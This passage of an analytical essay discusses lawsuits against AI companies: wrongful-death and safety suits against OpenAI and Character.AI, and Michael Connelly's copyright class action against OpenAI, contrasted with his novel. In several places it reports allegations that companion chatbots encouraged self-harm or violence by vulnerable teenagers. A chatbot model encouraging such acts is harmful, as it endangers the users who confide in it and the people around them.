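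Lawsuits over violence are still a minority. The psychiatrists Frances, Pierre and Simpson (2026) counted at least ten cases against OpenAI and Character Technologies by the end of 2025, and seven of the ten people at the centre of them had died by suicide. The total has grown quickly since, and by 1 December 2026 California had 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

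The family in that headline lost 15-year-old Mathias Habib. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of Mathias's sessions with ChatGPT. Evidence can be this detailed and still leave a jury much to infer, because neither word is dangerous in itself.

These cases have not yet settled whether existing law covers chatbots' contribution to self-harm or violence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post from a University of Minnesota law journal, concluded in March that courts still had to decide this question. In December KQED described the families in San Francisco as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

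State governments have taken a different approach. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October, after Florida did in June. The eight mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, and they include violence among the harms. This may let them avoid the hardest part of proving causation, because a state can try to prove that a company misled parents without proving that a particular message caused a particular death.

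### Arguments for and against suing

The best argument for these lawsuits is that they bring out facts. Garcia's complaint put her son's conversations on the public record, and discovery can force a company to hand over documents it would never publish. But if a case settles early, most of those documents may remain unseen. Such evidence can also emerge without a trial, since the eight attorneys general could already draw on whistleblowers and OpenAI's own admissions.

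Lawsuits can also compensate families, which an age limit or a safety test cannot do. Because the terms of the Character.AI settlements are secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the money was fair or whether the companies promised to change anything. Randolph can hold out for a public apology and safeguards because Connelly needs a trial for his plot. A real parent has good reasons to accept an offer, since settling avoids years of hearings and the risk of losing. But a settlement may leave other families without the precedent they hoped for.

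Social media companies have also settled at the last minute. *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (Bloomberg Government, January 2026) reported that TikTok reached a deal hours before jury selection in the first trial over addictive design, a week after Snap settled. But the woman who had sued both companies continued her claims against Meta and YouTube, so a company cannot always keep a dispute out of court by settling its own part.

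Garcia's lawyers said Conway's ruling sent "a clear signal" to AI companies. Deterrence appeals to people who have given up on persuasion, and Frances and colleagues complain that shaming the companies does not work "because they have no shame". But deterrence depends on companies expecting to lose more in court than they gain from a risky product, and secret settlements make those losses hard for other companies to estimate. Lawsuits could also deter too much. AEI explains that Character Technologies objected to Garcia's request for a court order that would fundamentally change how its chatbots worked, which would affect users who had come to no harm.

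Courts are also slow, and they usually act after somebody has been hurt. Garcia's settlement came nearly two years after her son's death. Doe asked Congress for independent certification of AI products before release, clear liability, and the right to a public day in court. Those measures are a more complete remedy than the one Haller pursues, since even a complete win against Tidalwaiv would come too late for Rebecca.

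## How his safety concerns differ from his copyright complaint

Connelly is also a named plaintiff in a class action, a lawsuit that a few people bring on behalf of a larger group with the same complaint. The main defendant is OpenAI. He discusses the lawsuit in several of the interviews about the novel, and it is easy to confuse with his safety concerns because both are complaints about AI companies. But the lawsuit is about copyright in books and does not depend on whether a chatbot endangered a child.

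### The Authors Guild lawsuit

The Authors Guild, the oldest and largest professional organisation for published writers in the United States, sued OpenAI in federal court in Manhattan on 19 September 2023. Press accounts disagree about how many writers joined the suit. The Irish Times counts Connelly and nine others, Maguire counts twelve in all, and Prospect says "nearly 20". The Authors Guild's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) lists 17: Connelly, John Grisham, Scott Turow, David Baldacci, Douglas Preston, George R.R. Martin, Jodi Picoult, Jonathan Franzen, George Saunders, Sylvia Day, Mary Bly, Elin Hilderbrand, Victor LaValle, Christina Baker Kline, Roxana Robinson, Rachel Vail and Maya Shanbhag Lang. The court later combined the case with other class actions, and the list changed. In September 2026 the Authors Guild (2026) named 13 authors, but only Baldacci, Connelly, Day, Franzen, Grisham,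 Martin and Picoult were from the original group.

The authors allege that OpenAI copied their books without permission or payment and trained the models behind ChatGPT on them. In 2023 they could only suspect that the copies came from websites that distribute pirated books. Discovery has since given them more evidence. In the Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026), their lawyers say that an OpenAI employee downloaded books from one such site, Library Genesis (LibGen), in late 2018, and that the company later downloaded more. They also say that OpenAI hid the source in a research paper by renaming two collections, known internally as "Libgen1" and "Libgen 2", as "Books1" and "Books2".

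The Authors Guild (2023) claimed that OpenAI had used all or many of 46 works of fiction by Connelly. ChatGPT could summarise *The Black Echo*, *The Poet* and *The Crossing*, and on request it outlined a sequel to *The Lincoln Lawyer* called "The City's Shadows". A summary alone is weak evidence of copying, since a model might pick up a plot from reviews, although the plaintiffs say ChatGPT's summaries usually contain details that reviews lack. This evidence matters less now because the plaintiffs' lawyers say the defendants no longer dispute the copying.

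OpenAI and Microsoft argue that the copying was fair use, an exception in US copyright law. The Guild added Microsoft as a defendant in December 2023. To decide whether a use is fair, a judge weighs its purpose, the kind of work, how much of the work was taken, and the effect on the market for the original. According to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026), the companies say their models "learn" from books rather than reproduce them, while the other side says unlicensed copying has produced competing products. The Authors Alliance, another writers' group, filed a brief supporting the companies, as did the American Library Association.

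In April 2025 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation sent the case and about a dozen like it to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, though OpenAI had asked for a court in northern California, according to the panel's *Transfer Order*. In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to rule without a trial. They had finished their written arguments by 24 November, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), and Stein was to hold a hearing before deciding. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI could lawfully train its models on Connelly's books.

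### The Anthropic settlement

A similar case in California has gone further. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. But he let the claims over its pirated copies proceed toward trial, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reported. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion.

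The interviews give different figures for each writer's share. The Irish Times reports $2,500 per book, while Maguire gives $3,000 for each of about 500,000 authors. Dividing $1.5 billion by The Irish Times's estimate of 500,000 books gives $3,000 per book rather than per author.

Connelly called the judge's ruling "a mixed bag" for the Guild's case. If he meant Alsup's ruling, he was right. Anthropic won on training but still paid over pirated copies, so other companies may learn only to buy their books first. Stein does not have to follow Alsup on training, but he has let the authors pursue a claim over OpenAI's downloads, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Shake Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit* (2025).

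### Why Connelly is suing

The Irish Times says the Guild invited Connelly to be one of the faces of the lawsuit. He told the newspaper that copyright laws seemed to have been "just totally ignored". He told Maguire, "I liken it to piracy", and complained that OpenAI had neither told nor asked him. If the authors are right about LibGen, the downloading was piracy. The comparison is weaker for training, because ChatGPT doesn't usually give its users the novel itself, as a pirated download would.

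Connelly told Prospect that he was acting for writers without his means and was "not looking for a windfall". He wants companies to stop scraping novels or else negotiate and pay, which would let OpenAI use his books if he agreed to the terms. The lawsuit asks for damages and a permanent injunction, a court order against further infringement. When the Authors Guild (2023) announced the suit, Scott Sholder, one of the lawyers, said that the plaintiffs "don't object to the development of generative AI". Connelly takes the same position on safety. He objects to how companies behave but expects the technology to do good.

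### The two complaints compared

| | Safety concern | Copyright complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | Children, other vulnerable users and anyone they hurt | Authors and publishers |
| The wrong | A company releases a chatbot that encourages harm | A company copies books without consent, and its chatbot may imitate them |
| Legal basis | Mainly negligence and product liability | The Copyright Act |
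| Main defence | Free speech; doubt about what caused the harm | Fair use |
| Remedy | Safety tests, age limits and crisis procedures; compensation for families | Payment or licences; an order to stop |
| Connelly's position | Observer and novelist | Named plaintiff |

Connelly's copyright complaint and his safety concerns both cover what goes into a model and what comes out. Six days after *The Proving Ground* appeared, Stein refused to dismiss the authors' claim that ChatGPT's replies infringe their copyrights. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reported that he relied on two replies about Martin's novels. A jury could find these too similar to the originals in setting, plot and characters, according to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025), although Stein left open whether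 fair use would excuse them.

Both complaints involve training. The publisher's description of the novel in Bookreporter's *Michael Connelly, author of The Proving Ground* mentions a "lack of training guardrails", and Tidalwaiv is at fault because it never trained Clair for teenagers. In the copyright case, the objection is that OpenAI trained on other people's text. The complaints also concern different faults in a chatbot's replies. The outline of "The City's Shadows" might infringe Connelly's copyright, but it would not endanger anyone who read it.

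Resolving Connelly's copyright complaint would not resolve his safety concerns, or vice versa. Suppose a company pays every author whose books it uses, Connelly included, but offers teenagers a companion chatbot without testing how it talks about guns. The chatbot could still tell a boy that it is okay to shoot someone, because licensing the books doesn't change its replies. Now suppose a second company takes the same books from LibGen but keeps children out, tests its chatbot for months and refers anyone in distress to a crisis service. Parents would have little to complain about, but Connelly could still sue over the books.

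The two kinds of plaintiff also have to prove different things. An author has to show ownership and copying before fair use becomes an issue, while a parent like Megan Garcia has to connect a chatbot's words to what a particular person then did, which is often harder.

### "Guardrails" and the "Wild West"

Connelly sometimes combines the two complaints. In The Irish Times, he uses "guardrails" for both limits on AI and copyright rules. The interviewer helped to connect the subjects by moving from the fictional case to Connelly's "real-life battle". With Maguire, Connelly made the connection himself, saying that Haller calls AI the Wild West because it has no regulations and then immediately discussing OpenAI's use of 41 of his books.

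The phrase "Wild West" suits Connelly's safety concerns better than his copyright complaint. When the novel came out, no law required companies to test a companion chatbot before releasing it. Copyright law already existed, and the authors' lawyers call their lawsuit a "straightforward infringement case" under "well-established law". Connelly is accusing chatbot makers of exploiting a lack of rules and OpenAI of ignoring existing ones. He still has some reason to speak of establishing rules for copyright, since courts have not settled how fair use applies to AI training.

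The lawsuit involves one guardrail in the technical sense. According to the complaint, ChatGPT used to quote accurately from copyrighted books but later began refusing requests for verbatim excerpts. This refusal limits output, as the guardrails Haller finds missing from Clair would, but it protects authors. It cannot undo the earlier copying, and the authors say the model can still produce the quotations.

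Both complaints are also about companies that act first and leave other people to object, which Connelly can fairly criticise wherever he sees it. But each complaint needs its own evidence, because proof that OpenAI pirated his novels would not show that ChatGPT is dangerous for children.

### "Soulless" books

His third concern is that today's "soulless" AI fiction will improve until publishers and writers disappear. Neither better safeguards nor payment for training would prevent this. A chatbot that was safe for children and trained only on licensed books might still write thrillers that readers preferred, or at least found good enough for the price.

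The lawsuit addresses part of this worry, because fair use depends partly on harm to the market. The authors' lawyers call OpenAI's models "an existential threat" to people who write and publish books, and say the models can produce competing books in minutes. One example of the tailored books Connelly fears comes from the Guild, which quotes Tarun Gogineni, OpenAI's head of model writing quality, as describing a "research mission" to have the models write the last two books of Martin's unfinished series.

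However, copyright does not generally protect authors from competition. A new thriller with its own plot and characters would not necessarily infringe, even if a model had learned to write it from Connelly. The authors therefore argue that AI-written books dilute the whole market. Judge Vince Chhabria was sympathetic to that argument in a case against Meta, but Stein made it harder for them to prove on 6 October 2026, when he barred them from relying on a study of market dilution. The order, which PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026) describes as one paragraph long, removed some of their evidence but did not decide the argument.

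If AI fiction is soulless, readers may not want much of it. Connelly answers that it will get better, while the authors' lawyers point to how quickly and cheaply it can be produced. Both may be right, but Connelly's forecast is about readers' future tastes, whereas his safety concern rests on cases that have already happened.

### Whether the lawsuit colours his views on safety

Connelly told The Strand Magazine that he avoids ChatGPT because he doesn't want to use AI "while I'm suing AI", although he thinks anyone with a phone is probably using AI in some form. He is describing a dispute with two companies as a dispute with a whole technology. His wording also suggests that the lawsuit affects how he approaches the subject.

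Connelly has money at stake in the copyright complaint. LawFuel's *Lincoln Lawyer Creator Joins Grisham in AI Copyright Battle Worth Billions* puts the maximum damages at $150,000 a book, or $6.9 million for all 46 works in the complaint. At Anthropic's rate of $3,000 a book, the total would be $138,000, before any share for his publishers. Those sums seem unlikely to drive the opinions of a novelist who has sold about 90 million books. He has more to lose if AI damages publishing, and he was also promoting a thriller whose villain is an AI company.

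Connelly's alarm about child safety would help him little in court, because fair use does not depend on whether ChatGPT is safe. The two cases behind the novel also concerned Replika and Character.AI, neither of which he is suing. OpenAI has since faced safety claims of its own. In a case separate from the authors' lawsuit, Florida accuses it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while the product gave dangerous advice, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* (Levine, 2026).

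Connelly sued OpenAI thirteen months before Garcia sued Character.AI, so he already had a grievance against one AI company when he read her complaint against another. This may have made him more willing to repeat her allegations as fact. But he also praises AI in the same interviews, which he probably wouldn't do if he were trying to attack the industry.

His lack of direct experience probably matters more than the money. Using ChatGPT for an afternoon might have corrected his belief that programmers had "coded" what a chatbot tells a child. But it would not have shown him how a lonely 14-year-old responds after months of conversation, and the transcripts in Garcia's complaint are better evidence of that. His praise for AI in medicine seems to be just as second-hand, so inexperience has not simply made him more hostile to AI.
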